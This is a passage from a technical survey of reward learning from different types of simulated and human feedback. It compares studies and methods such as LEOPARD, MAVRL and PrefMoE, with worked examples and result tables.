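Metz and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with six simulated types of feedback and far more labels. For each environment, they trained five expert policies on the true reward and kept the best four. They then cut segments of up to 50 steps from runs by 20 versions of these policies, saved at different stages of training, so the segments range from clumsy to skilled. They used 10,000 segments for each type of feedback except descriptions, for which they used 10,000 clusters of similar steps.

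| Type | What one label contains | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10, from ten equal bands of return | Squared error |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher return | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | An expert segment, preferred to random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | An expert segment, preferred to the one it replaces | Cross-entropy |
| Description | The average true reward of a cluster | Squared error |
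| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward | Cross-entropy |

Metz and colleagues used ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each environment, they built five separate datasets, trained a reward model on each, froze it, and trained a new policy by interaction. The reward model is a six-layer network that averages four overlapping sub-networks. The labels in the main experiment contain no errors, and the comparisons leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation.

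In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. On Swimmer, a jointed body that moves through fluid, demonstrations did best. On both Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, policies fell well short of those trained on the true reward. On Humanoid, policies came close to the experts, and demonstrations were among the successful types. Metz and colleagues report these results as learning curves without a table of final returns, so the order of the types is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

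Demonstrations may have succeeded on Swimmer partly because good movements there take a long time to produce rewards. The Swimmer experts trained with a discount factor of 0.9999, against 0.98 or 0.99 for the other bodies, so much of an action's value lay far in the future. A reward learned from demonstrations credits expert-like movement immediately, which could make the task easier. Metz and colleagues do not test this explanation.

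The ranking of feedback types depends partly on the reward model's design. An earlier pilot on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, compared a single network with the averaged output of several networks. Averaging made comparisons and descriptions perform as well as the true reward, but it made ratings, demonstrations and corrections perform worse than they did with a single network. The pilot used labels for single steps and only four runs per condition, but if a type's rank reflected only what the feedback contains, changing the network shouldn't change it.

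The number of labels matters too. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons worked better than demonstrations, contrary to what Larian and colleagues' results would suggest. However, Metz and colleagues pair each demonstration with a single random segment, which discards most of the constraints that make a demonstration efficient in Larian and colleagues' analysis.

### Adding errors

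To test sensitivity to mistakes, Metz and colleagues add noise to the quantities behind the labels. They call the noise level $\beta$, but unlike with the rationality coefficient, a larger value means less reliable feedback. For ratings, the noise has a standard deviation of $10\beta$, and the result must stay between 1 and 10. At $\beta = 0.5$, a true 10 becomes 6.6 on average and a true 1 becomes 4.4. For comparisons, they add noise to the returns and recompute the winner, so the winner changes more often when the original returns are close. For descriptions, the noise is proportional to the range of the cluster rewards.

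Performance was often surprisingly robust to noise. It held up best with descriptions, dropping sharply only on Swimmer and sometimes even improving. Hopper and HalfCheetah were generally less sensitive than Swimmer. Moderate noise could also help with corrections, which Metz and colleagues attribute to label smoothing, where the model no longer learns to separate pairs that are nearly equal. The theory of noisy comparisons suggests a related reason, which is that if the labels of close pairs sometimes flip, they contain some information about the size of the gap. Some of the improvements could also be due to chance, since there were three runs per noise level.

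The test is least realistic for demonstrations. Metz and colleagues add noise to the recorded states and actions without running the simulator again, so a mistake doesn't affect the states that follow, as it would for a real demonstrator. Baur and colleagues instead simulated a demonstrator who chose actions less reliably than the model assumed. The score from demonstrations alone fell from 80.4 to 15.0 on the cliff grid and from 95.0 to 9.9 on the sparse one. The equivalent error for comparisons cut the scores from 59.2 to 46.9 and from 80.0 to 20.0. Each grid had only one demonstration, so a single bad run affected all the data, and larger sets might be less sensitive to such errors. Still, demonstrations probably appeared robust in the larger study partly because of the kind of noise it used.

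### How far to trust the ranking

Simulated descriptions benefit from a precision that people could hardly match. The amount of information in a label also depends on the kind of feedback. A comparison provides at most one bit and a ten-point rating at most 3.3 bits, while a description is an exact number with no such limit.

Precision can't be the whole explanation, however, because descriptive preferences also did well and each contains at most one bit. Like descriptions, they concern a single averaged step instead of a 50-step segment, and the clusters cover all the recorded data. Feedback from people might keep these properties if researchers could show them single moments in a form they can judge. The strong results for descriptions are a reason to try asking about shorter stretches of behavior, but they don't show that people's descriptions would work better than their comparisons.

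Demonstrations and corrections depend on the experts, which were policies trained on the true reward that the new policy was supposed to do without. For each starting state, the simulator kept the best of four attempts. Few people could control a simulated humanoid's joints. The experts also fell short of optimal by unknown amounts. On Walker2d, the best reached a return of 5,860 and the fourth best only 3,717, while on the other five bodies the fourth was within 12% of the best. Ratings and comparisons come directly from the true reward, so they don't have these flaws. Metz and colleagues name the flaws as the main limitation of their simulator.

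They also tried basing ratings and comparisons on a version of regret, using the experts' estimates of future return. For the simulated bodies, this measure closely tracked ordinary return, so modelling human judgement with one rather than the other would probably have made little difference. The choice could matter much more in tasks with rare rewards, where a short segment may contain no reward at all.

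Comparing equal numbers of labels is also unfair if some kinds take longer to give. At the speeds White and colleagues and Merker and colleagues measured on other tasks, 10,000 ratings would take 12 hours, 10,000 comparisons 19 hours, and 10,000 demonstrations between 42 and 47 hours. In the time needed for 10,000 comparisons, people could therefore give about 16,000 ratings or 4,300 demonstrations. The estimate for ratings is too high, because the timed ratings were a choice between good and bad rather than a mark out of ten.

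The three studies here that rank the feedback types all used simulated feedback. On their project page, Metz and colleagues describe human feedback as a next step. The closest test with people is White and colleagues' experiment, which covered only ratings and comparisons. For ratings alone, Kharyal and colleagues compared simulated labels with those of eight people and found that the simulated labels produced only slightly better policies. That is encouraging for ratings, but it can't support a ranking, because moving from simulation to people might worsen results much more for other types. Unlike a program, people can find a high-scoring segment clumsy, as the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* did, and they must learn the controls before they can demonstrate a task.

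## Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Demonstrations contain little information about places the expert avoids, and comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the level of the reward. A learner could fill some of these gaps by using several types of feedback. It must then treat each type as evidence about the same reward and decide how much each counts when they disagree.

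### Every answer as a choice

In reward-rational choice, the model of Jeon and colleagues, every type of feedback is a choice among options that stand for trajectories. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $g$ maps each one to its trajectory, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(g(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(g(c'))}}$$

where $R$ is the return. Comparing, correcting and switching off differ only in their options and in what those options map to.

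Suppose the delivery robot can cut through the lobby or take a longer way round, and we don't know whether crossing the lobby is harmless or costs 2. The long way has a return of 2 in either case. The short way has a return of 3 if the lobby is harmless and 1 if it isn't. With $\beta = 1$, three different objections to the lobby have these probabilities:

| Feedback | Options | If the lobby is harmless | If it costs 2 |
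|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: prefers the long way | The two routes | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Correction: pushes the robot onto the long way | No push, a small push, a large push | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Switching off at the lobby door | Continue, or stand still from now on | 0.12 | 0.50 |

After a small push, the robot would cross only a corner of the lobby, for a return of 2.5 or 1.5. If someone switches the robot off at the door, it keeps the reward of 1 it has already earned.

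If the answers are independent given the reward, we can multiply their probabilities. The three objections together are then 31 times as likely if the lobby costs 2. If we start from even odds, they raise the probability of a costly lobby to 0.97, while the comparison alone raises it to 0.73. We can multiply probabilities in this way for any mixture of feedback types, and each type can have its own $\beta$.

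The independence assumption often fails. Someone may push the robot, see it drift back and then switch it off. The model would count the push and the switch-off as separate evidence, although the second followed from the first. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the choice of feedback type is informative. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it has shown that stopping seemed more appropriate than correcting, and the product above leaves out this information.

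### Are people's errors random?

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by how little it assumes about a person's choices beyond how far they fall short of the best option on average. Of all the distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related class of models, in which the person perceives each option's hidden value with some error.

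Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that real errors have patterns. (The Boltzmann distribution is another name for the exponential formula.) They argue that feedback depends on the person, the setting and the moment. A novice may judge a task well but demonstrate it badly, a doctor may assess an AI system's output more cautiously than the average smartphone user, and anyone's energy can change during a session. Changes over time are a particular problem when combining types of feedback. If people demonstrate at the start of a session and rate clips at the end, the effects of tiredness will look like a property of ratings. Lindner and El-Assady list eighteen research questions but propose no replacement model, and they concede that more realistic models would probably make learning harder.

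*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the stronger objection that if the formula can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on the bias. They simulated people who were short-sighted, focused on the most intense moment, or misjudged how likely good outcomes were. No value of $\beta$ describes any of these people exactly. For the first two biases, fitting $\beta$ to the person's behaviour still produced better rewards than assuming $\beta = 1$. For the third, it made little difference. In many cases, a learner that knew the exact bias did far better than either approach.

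Even a good fit doesn't guarantee the right reward. When Ghosal and colleagues made the simulated people extremely short-sighted, the formula reproduced their behaviour closely, but about equally well with every reward the researchers sampled.

### Assuming the wrong β

When a learner multiplies likelihoods, $\beta$ sets the weight of each feedback type. Suppose that of two candidate rewards, the first makes the corridor route better by 1 and the second makes the kitchen route better by 1. Each choice of the corridor multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by $e^{\beta}$, and each choice of the kitchen divides them by the same amount. Suppose three comparisons with $\beta = 1$ favour the corridor, but a clumsy demonstrator steers the robot through the kitchen. If the learner assumes $\beta = 5$ for the demonstration, the odds are $e^{3-5}$, so the probability that the corridor is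 better falls to 0.12. If it assumes $\beta = 0.5$ for the demonstration instead, the probability is 0.92.

Prior work usually fixes $\beta$ at the same value for every type of feedback, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested this choice in small grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. They estimated $\beta$ from a simulated person's answers under four known rewards, with five answers for each, and then used five new answers to learn an unknown reward. The estimated $\beta$ worked nearly as well as the true one. Assuming $\beta = 1$ worked much worse when the simulated person was less reliable than that value implies. Assuming too low a value did less harm.

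The harm comes from overconfidence. If route A is better than route B by 1 and the person picks B by mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is 0.27 with $\beta = 1$ but only 0.00005 with $\beta = 10$. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this likelihood shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. They also offer a proof that, for a person who never errs, the true reward remains a best fit whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. That proof is incomplete because it shows only that the person's choice is the best option under the true reward, and another reward that separates the same options more widely may fit better. Their advice to err toward a low $\beta$ therefore rests mainly on the simulations.

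Underestimating $\beta$ can also lead to a worse reward when the robot chooses which type of feedback to request. In one test, the simulated person had a $\beta$ of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Assuming 1 for all three made comparisons look less useful than they were, so the robot asked for the wrong feedback and learned a worse reward. In the corridor example, underestimating $\beta$ for only the most reliable type would change the relative weights, but underestimating every $\beta$ by the same factor would not.

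In a user study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrating hard. Fitting $\beta$ improved the rewards learned from demonstrations and helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. To calibrate $\beta$ this way, a researcher must tell people which reward to pursue, and they must act as though it were their own. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate $\beta$ when the reward is unknown.

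### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

Two types of feedback are often combined by using them one after the other. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) first trained a policy to imitate human players, then improved it using a reward learned from comparisons and demonstrations. Using demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A policy that can already play gives people more informative clips to compare than one that moves at random.

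Jeon and colleagues found support for this order. When a robot picked the type of feedback expected to be most informative, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best type depends on how reliable people are. At low values of $\beta$, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even with the same $\beta$ for both. An unreliable demonstrator may choose any of a huge number of trajectories, many of them uninformative, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two trajectories, both informative.

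Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe the staged approach as standard and cite work on robots by Bıyık and colleagues (2022) as another example. They warn that the second stage may lose information that only the demonstrations contained. This can happen when the learner passes only a single fitted network to the second stage and then fits the comparisons with no penalty for contradicting the demonstrations. A learner that instead keeps its full probability distribution over rewards avoids this loss. It multiplies together the likelihoods of the two kinds of feedback, so it gets the same result in either order.

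### Adding up losses

Another option is to train on all types together and minimise a weighted sum of their losses. The influence of each type then also depends on whether its loss is summed or averaged over the data. For example, a dataset might contain one demonstration of 50 steps, with four possible actions at each step, and 25 comparisons. An untrained model has a loss of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ on each demonstrated action and 0.69 on each comparison. If the losses are summed, demonstrations contribute 69 and comparisons 17, a ratio of four to one. If they are averaged, the ratio is two to one. Sampling demonstrations more often during training would change the ratio again, and none of these ratios is based on what people know or how reliable they are.

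*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) treats all three types of feedback as deliberate improvements to the robot's behaviour. The method slightly deforms a trajectory to generate alternatives, then trains the reward model to score the human's input above them. Baur and colleagues object that design choices such as sampling rates determine how much influence each type has.

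Brown and colleagues add that comparing a demonstration only with nearby alternatives loses much of the information in it. If the robot compares a smooth walk down the corridor only with wobbly versions of the same walk, it learns that wobbling is bad but nothing about the kitchen. The random segments that Metz and colleagues pair with demonstrations have the opposite weakness, since they are too easy to tell from expert behaviour.

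### Converting everything to orderings

LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, avoids separate losses by turning all feedback into orderings of trajectories. A comparison puts one segment above another. A good demonstration goes above everything the agent has done, and a failed one goes below. People can also rank the demonstrations. For each trajectory with something below it, LEOPARD computes the probability of choosing that trajectory over all those below it:

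$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \text{ below } \tau} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Suppose the model gives a good demonstration a return of 3, two of the agent's routes 2 and 0, and a failed demonstration −1. With $\beta = 1$, the good demonstration beats the other three with probability 0.70, and the agent's routes beat the failed one with probabilities 0.95 and 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these three probabilities, or 0.72. Brown and colleagues prove that a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees that every compared pair is in the right order. The order can also be right when the loss is slightly higher, as in this example. The full method adds a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from step to step.

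In the experiments, a program supplied the feedback, and policies trained by interacting with the environment. The baseline learned a reward from demonstrations using deep inverse reinforcement learning, then refined it with comparisons. The table gives the average true return over 16 runs, with the baseline using the best of four training settings on each task.

| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
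|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Staged, demonstrations then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
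| First stage only, good demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD beat the staged method by a wide margin on every task. The staged method also did worse than its first stage alone, which fits the warning about forgetting. But the runs that used only demonstrations had twice as many of them, and a badly tuned second stage could also explain the drop. The comparison was also biased because LEOPARD could use the ranking of the demonstrations, which the staged method could not, and because the researchers chose the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well. The staged method's score of 1 on Cliff Walking excludes seven of its 16 runs, because the researchers removed runs with extremely low returns on that task.

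The benefit of mixing types is less clear. Mixtures combined a share of the full amount of each type, so they weren't simply given more feedback. Adding comparisons to good demonstrations raised LEOPARD's average on two tasks and lowered it on the other two, and none of these differences exceeds two standard errors. Adding failed demonstrations lowered the average on Half Cheetah and Ant, with or without comparisons. On Cliff Walking, it raised the average from 580 to 883 without comparisons but lowered it from 670 to 514 with them. (The text names the mixture of all three types as best on Cliff Walking, but the scores put good and failed demonstrations first.)

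Conversion can also create false labels. The rule that demonstrations are better than anything the agent does becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. If someone demonstrates route B and the agent discovers route A, which is better by 1, the true reward has a loss of 1.31 on that pair, and training lowers A's reward. Brown and colleagues suggest that LEOPARD could work offline with existing comparisons and trajectories. The stored trajectories would then replace the agent's behaviour, and the rule would be false from the start if any of them were better than the demonstrations.

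### Averaging separate reward models

A researcher can also train one reward model per type and average their outputs. This is easy to do, since each type keeps its own loss, but the outputs may be on very different scales. Suppose three models prefer route A and a fourth, trained on marks out of ten, prefers route B:

| Model | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 0 |
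| Corrections | 1 | 0 |
| Ratings | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 |

Route B wins because the ratings model outputs larger numbers. Comparisons alone can't prevent this, because the scale of a reward learned from them depends on the assumed $\beta$.

The usual remedy is to standardise each model's outputs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, every model then gives its preferred route 1 and the other −1, and route A wins by 0.5 to −0.5. However, this treats all models as equally informative, so a reward made of random numbers would have as much influence as an accurate one. Standardising can also change the task when a run can end early. If every step earns a positive reward, the agent has a reason to keep going, but subtracting the mean makes some rewards negative, so the agent may do better by ending the run.

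Metz and colleagues standardised the outputs of their six models with a running mean and standard deviation before averaging them. They also tried weighting each model by the inverse of the standard deviation between its sub-networks, which gives more weight to models whose sub-networks agree. If two models predict 1 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, the weights are 10 and 2.5 and the combined reward is 0.6. Sub-networks can agree and still be wrong, since all of them learned from the same labels.

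On HalfCheetah, the combined reward matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, it performed at or below that average. Differences in scale can't fully explain the Walker2d result, because the researchers had already standardised the outputs.

The HalfCheetah pilot also suggests that including a poor type of feedback can make the average perform worse. Corrections were the weakest type there, and every pair without them did better than either of its types alone. Larger combinations also improved when corrections were left out. However, each condition had only four runs. The researchers also knew which type was weakest because they could score policies with the true reward, and someone with only human feedback would need another way to find out.

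### How MAVRL works

Baur and colleagues train a single reward model on all types at once. They aim for the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reward in light of all the feedback. Computing it exactly is impractical, so MAVRL uses variational inference, which means fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labels from each feedback type.
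2. Pass every state and action in those labels through a shared reward encoder. This network outputs a normal distribution for the reward of each step, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Draw a reward $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ for each step, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Written this way, the draw still lets training adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
4. Estimate action values with an auxiliary network, $Q$.
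5. Compute the likelihood of each label with the formula for its type. Comparisons and ratings use the sum of the drawn rewards, while demonstrations and stops use the action values.
6. Update both networks to increase the objective

$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}^{(m)}}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log p^{(m)}(y \mid R, Q)\big] \;-\; \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{TD}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$$

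Here $m$ indexes the feedback types, $\mathcal{D}^{(m)}$ holds the labels of type $m$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over rewards, and $p$ is the prior distribution over rewards before any feedback.

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one step, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 0 when the prediction matches the prior, 4.5 for a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1.8 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The term therefore discourages large predicted rewards, and confident predictions of small ones, unless the feedback supports them. When the feedback doesn't determine the level of the reward, the term does so by favouring rewards close to zero.

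The temporal-difference (TD) term ties each step's reward to the difference between successive action values. If that difference is −1 and the encoder predicts a mean of 0, the mismatch adds a penalty of 0.5 when $\sigma = 1$ and 2 when $\sigma = 0.5$, so the same error adds a larger penalty when the prediction is more confident.

Because the noise in each step is independent, the encoder can't represent correlations between the steps' rewards. Suppose the feedback shows that the rewards for route B's three steps add up to 2, but not which steps earned them. An accurate posterior would fix the total but leave the individual rewards uncertain. MAVRL can reduce uncertainty about the total only by reducing uncertainty about the individual rewards too.

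Adding a new type of feedback requires only a likelihood for it. The conference abstract by Baur and colleagues lists rankings among the feedback types, but the paper doesn't model them.

### Is there really no manual weighting?

Baur and colleagues say that MAVRL removes the need to choose how much weight to give each type of feedback. It has no explicit weights, but other settings have a similar effect.

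The noise parameters are the clearest case. On the grids, the model assumes $\beta = 5$ for comparisons and $\beta = 10$ for demonstrations. In the corridor example, a choice of this kind determined which route the learner inferred was better. These numbers at least describe how reliable people are, and researchers can estimate them from data. Baur and colleagues note that the model could also infer them, but they keep the assumed values fixed in their experiments on misjudged noise.

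The coefficient $\lambda_{\text{TD}}$ also affects the balance between types of feedback. Demonstrations and stops change the action values directly, but they affect the reward encoder only through the TD term, so they would have no effect on it if $\lambda_{\text{TD}}$ were 0. Raising the coefficient increases their influence on the encoder relative to that of comparisons and ratings, which act on it directly. The researchers tuned $\lambda_{\text{TD}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ separately for every environment and combination of types, using values from 0.001 to 2. They report that performance is stable over a broad range of values.

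The objective as printed also implicitly weights the types of feedback, because it averages the log-likelihood within each type. On the grids, one demonstration would therefore carry as much weight as all 64 comparisons together, whereas the product of likelihoods counts every label once. The settings tuned for one of the experiments include a switch for importance weighting, which may correct this, but whether to correct it is still a choice about weights.

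In that experiment, the search for settings scored each candidate by its policy's true return. Computing that return requires the true reward, so someone who has to learn the reward couldn't tune MAVRL this way.

### What combining the types achieved

The main test used a fixed number of labels for each type of feedback, so the model trained on all four types received the most. On each grid, that model had 385 labels, while the model trained on comparisons alone had 64. A second test fixed the total at 64 labels, or 256 for LunarLander, and included a search for the best way to divide them among the types. Scores are averages over ten runs, scaled so that a near-optimal policy scores 100.

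| Task | All four types, main test | Best single type, main test | All four types, equal budget | Best single type, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 100.0 | 84.1 | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 100.0 | 95.0 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Grid with trap | 95.3 | 78.3 | 46.3 | 74.5 |
| Acrobot | 97.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 |

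In the main test, combining all four types of feedback helped on the grids but not on the control tasks. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone did much better than the combination. The claim in the conference page's summary that combining types reliably beat any single one is therefore too strong.

With an equal budget, combining all four types no longer had a clear lead on any task, and it did worse than the best single type on two grids. Nearly all the methods scored close to 100 on Acrobot and CartPole, so those tasks can't be used to tell them apart. The grid results are also noisy, with standard errors of around 12 points for some scores. The search could have given almost the entire budget to the most useful type, so a good search should have come close to the best single score. It didn't, which suggests that the search missed good ways to divide the budget or that spreading 64 labels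 over four types left too few of each.

Some pairs of feedback types did well with the same budget. The best pair scored 99.1 on the cliff grid, against 61.6 for the best single type, and 88.2 on the sparse grid, against 70.0. These are the highest scores among six pairs, so they somewhat overstate the benefit of pairing, but the difference on the cliff grid is too large to dismiss. With a small budget, two complementary types may work better than four. The budget also counts a whole demonstration as one label, however long it takes to give.

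Averaging separately trained models scored 94.1 on the sparse grid, 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. All four scores are below those of the best single feedback type in the main test and those of MAVRL with four types. The gap is small on the sparse grid, but the other three gaps are large enough to favour joint training over averaging.

Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples many candidate rewards and keeps them in proportion to how well they explain the feedback. On the grids, MAVRL performed at least as well and took about 4.7 seconds, while MCMC took about 155. MCMC has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate, which made it impractical on the control tasks.

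In another experiment, the researchers kept the learned reward fixed, changed the environment, and trained new policies. They made actions fail at random on the grids, altered the lengths of Acrobot's two links, and increased gravity and wind on LunarLander. On the grids and Acrobot, rewards learned from all four types of feedback together performed better than those learned from single types. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone still did better than the combination. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations performed poorly under stronger gravity and wind. This is a good reason to learn a reward, since it can be used to train a new policy when the old movements no longer work.

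All the feedback in these experiments is simulated. Except in the tests with corrupted labels, the simulators follow much the same noise models that MAVRL assumes. The results therefore don't answer Lindner and El-Assady's objection, which concerns people whose errors don't follow those models.

### When one type is unreliable

Baur and colleagues corrupted one type of feedback at a time while the model still assumed it was reliable. For comparisons, they lowered the simulated person's $\beta$ to 0.01, which makes the answers almost random, while the model assumed 5. For demonstrations, the true value was 0.1 and the assumed value was 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor much slower to stop the agent than the model assumed.

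With all four types of feedback available, bad comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on any grid. On the sparse grid, the reported averages and standard errors match runs that either succeeded or failed completely, so a drop from 100 to 90 means that one run in ten failed.

Corrupting only the demonstrations did far more harm. The model kept 38% of its score on the cliff grid, 50% on the sparse grid and 77% on the trap grid. With all four types corrupted, it kept 43%, 50% and 56%. Baur and colleagues conclude that the quality of the demonstrations limits performance and that errors in the other types do no further harm. That fits the cliff and sparse grids, but on the trap grid, corrupting all four types was clearly worse than corrupting demonstrations alone.

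The number of labels probably explains part of the difference. Random errors in 64 comparisons partly cancel out, but each grid has only one demonstration, so nothing offsets its errors. The assumed $\beta$ of 10 also made the model treat that demonstration as almost completely reliable. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration would address the wrong $\beta$ directly, and a learner that estimated a value near 0.1 would give the bad demonstration little weight. Nobody has yet tested this calibration with MAVRL.

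## Training a policy on a learned reward without new experience

Fitting the reward model takes much less time than training the policy. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for a simulated robot in about two minutes, but training and testing the policy took about ten hours (*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody adds labels and the agent gathers no experience during policy training, so any error in the learned reward remains. Policy training also maximises the learned return, so it favours steps that the reward model overrates.

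### Relabelling and reward scale

For the walking and hopping tasks, Tu and colleagues train three small networks on 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons from Uni-RLHF. They stop training once the networks reproduce 96.8% of the labels, then use the networks' combined output as the reward for every recorded step. Each comparison provides only one label for the 400 step rewards in its two clips.

The scale of the learned rewards affects the policy. In its last step, for example, IQL trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each one by the exponential of a constant times its advantage (how far the action's estimated value exceeds the value of the state). With a constant of 1, an advantage of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.2. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the advantage to 2 and the weight to 7.4. If the learned rewards hardly differ from step to step, the policy copies good and bad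 actions almost equally.

Tu and colleagues found that their learned rewards differed very little between steps. Normalizing the rewards enlarges both the differences and the errors. Suppose one network gives steps X and Y rewards of 0.02 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.01. Averaging first gives 0.01 and 0.005, which normalize to 1 and −1, a large difference in favor of X even though the networks rank the steps in opposite orders. Tu and colleagues instead normalize each network's output before averaging, which here gives 0 for both steps. Without normalization, their average score on nine datasets fell from 82.9 to 80.3. With the true rewards, the same normalization made the policies worse, so it seems to compensate for a weak reward model rather than help in general.

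### Scoring steps or whole segments

A reward model that scores single steps can't take account of what happened before. People who judge a clip may react to its order, or to one moment more than the rest. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to read the whole segment. They replace the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum:

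$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment. *PEARL* (2023) explains that the weights come from an attention layer, which compares every step with every other.

Suppose the delivery robot makes two good moves and then nearly hits someone, with learned rewards of 1, 1 and −2. The plain sum is 0, the same as for a robot that stands still. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the clip scores −1.4, and the model predicts that people will prefer the stationary robot with probability 0.80. But relabelling uses only $\hat r_t$, and Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work, so the two clips count as equally good when the policy is trained.

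The learned reward can also be distorted when recordings are longer than the training clips. Tu and colleagues trained a Preference Transformer on 200-step clips and used it to relabel a hopping run of 712 steps. Because transformers handle positions absent from their training data badly, the team cut the run into shorter pieces, and the learned reward then rose and fell every 200 steps. The reward from a single-step network followed the jumps, the landings and the final fall much better. It also led to better policies, although Kim and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the transformer.

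*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) avoids the cuts by using a sliding window of the most recent steps. It is designed for labels from many people who apply different criteria. Four sub-networks, called experts, each produce a reward for every step, and a router weights these rewards based on the clip. If two experts give a step rewards of 2 and −1, and the router weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the combined reward is 1.1. An extra loss term keeps the router from sending everything to one expert.

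The comparison used IQL for every reward model. The locomotion and maze labels came from Uni-RLHF's 100 crowdworkers, and those for the robot arm from ten annotators. PrefMMT is the same transformer with one expert, and RIME-offline is a group of single-step networks that filters out suspicious labels. The table gives average scores, which are success rates in per cent for the robot arm:

| Tasks | Single-step model | RIME-offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
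|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Ant mazes (2 datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement over single-step models comes from reading the sequence, and the experts add another 7 points on locomotion. The experts add little on the robot arm, where PrefMMT did better on two of the five tasks. When the researchers flipped another 30% of the locomotion labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%. The two models scored about the same with labels from only ten of the crowdworkers, and the difference between them grew with the number of crowdworkers.

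That last result suggests that the experts help with varied labels. It doesn't show that they represent different people's preferences, because the router's input includes the clip but not who labelled it. If two workers disagree about the same pair, PrefMoE predicts one probability for both, as a single model does. It can only apply different criteria to different kinds of clip, and the policy still receives one reward.

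### An overrated action

Suppose 1,000 recorded runs of the delivery robot pass the foot of a staircase. The robot took the corridor in 980 of them and the stairs in 20. Few labelled clips show the stairs, and the reward model overrates them. A simple form of pessimism subtracts $c/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action recorded $n$ times. With $c = 10$:

| Action | Times recorded | True return | Learned return | Penalty | Learned return after penalty |
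|---|---|---|---|---|---|
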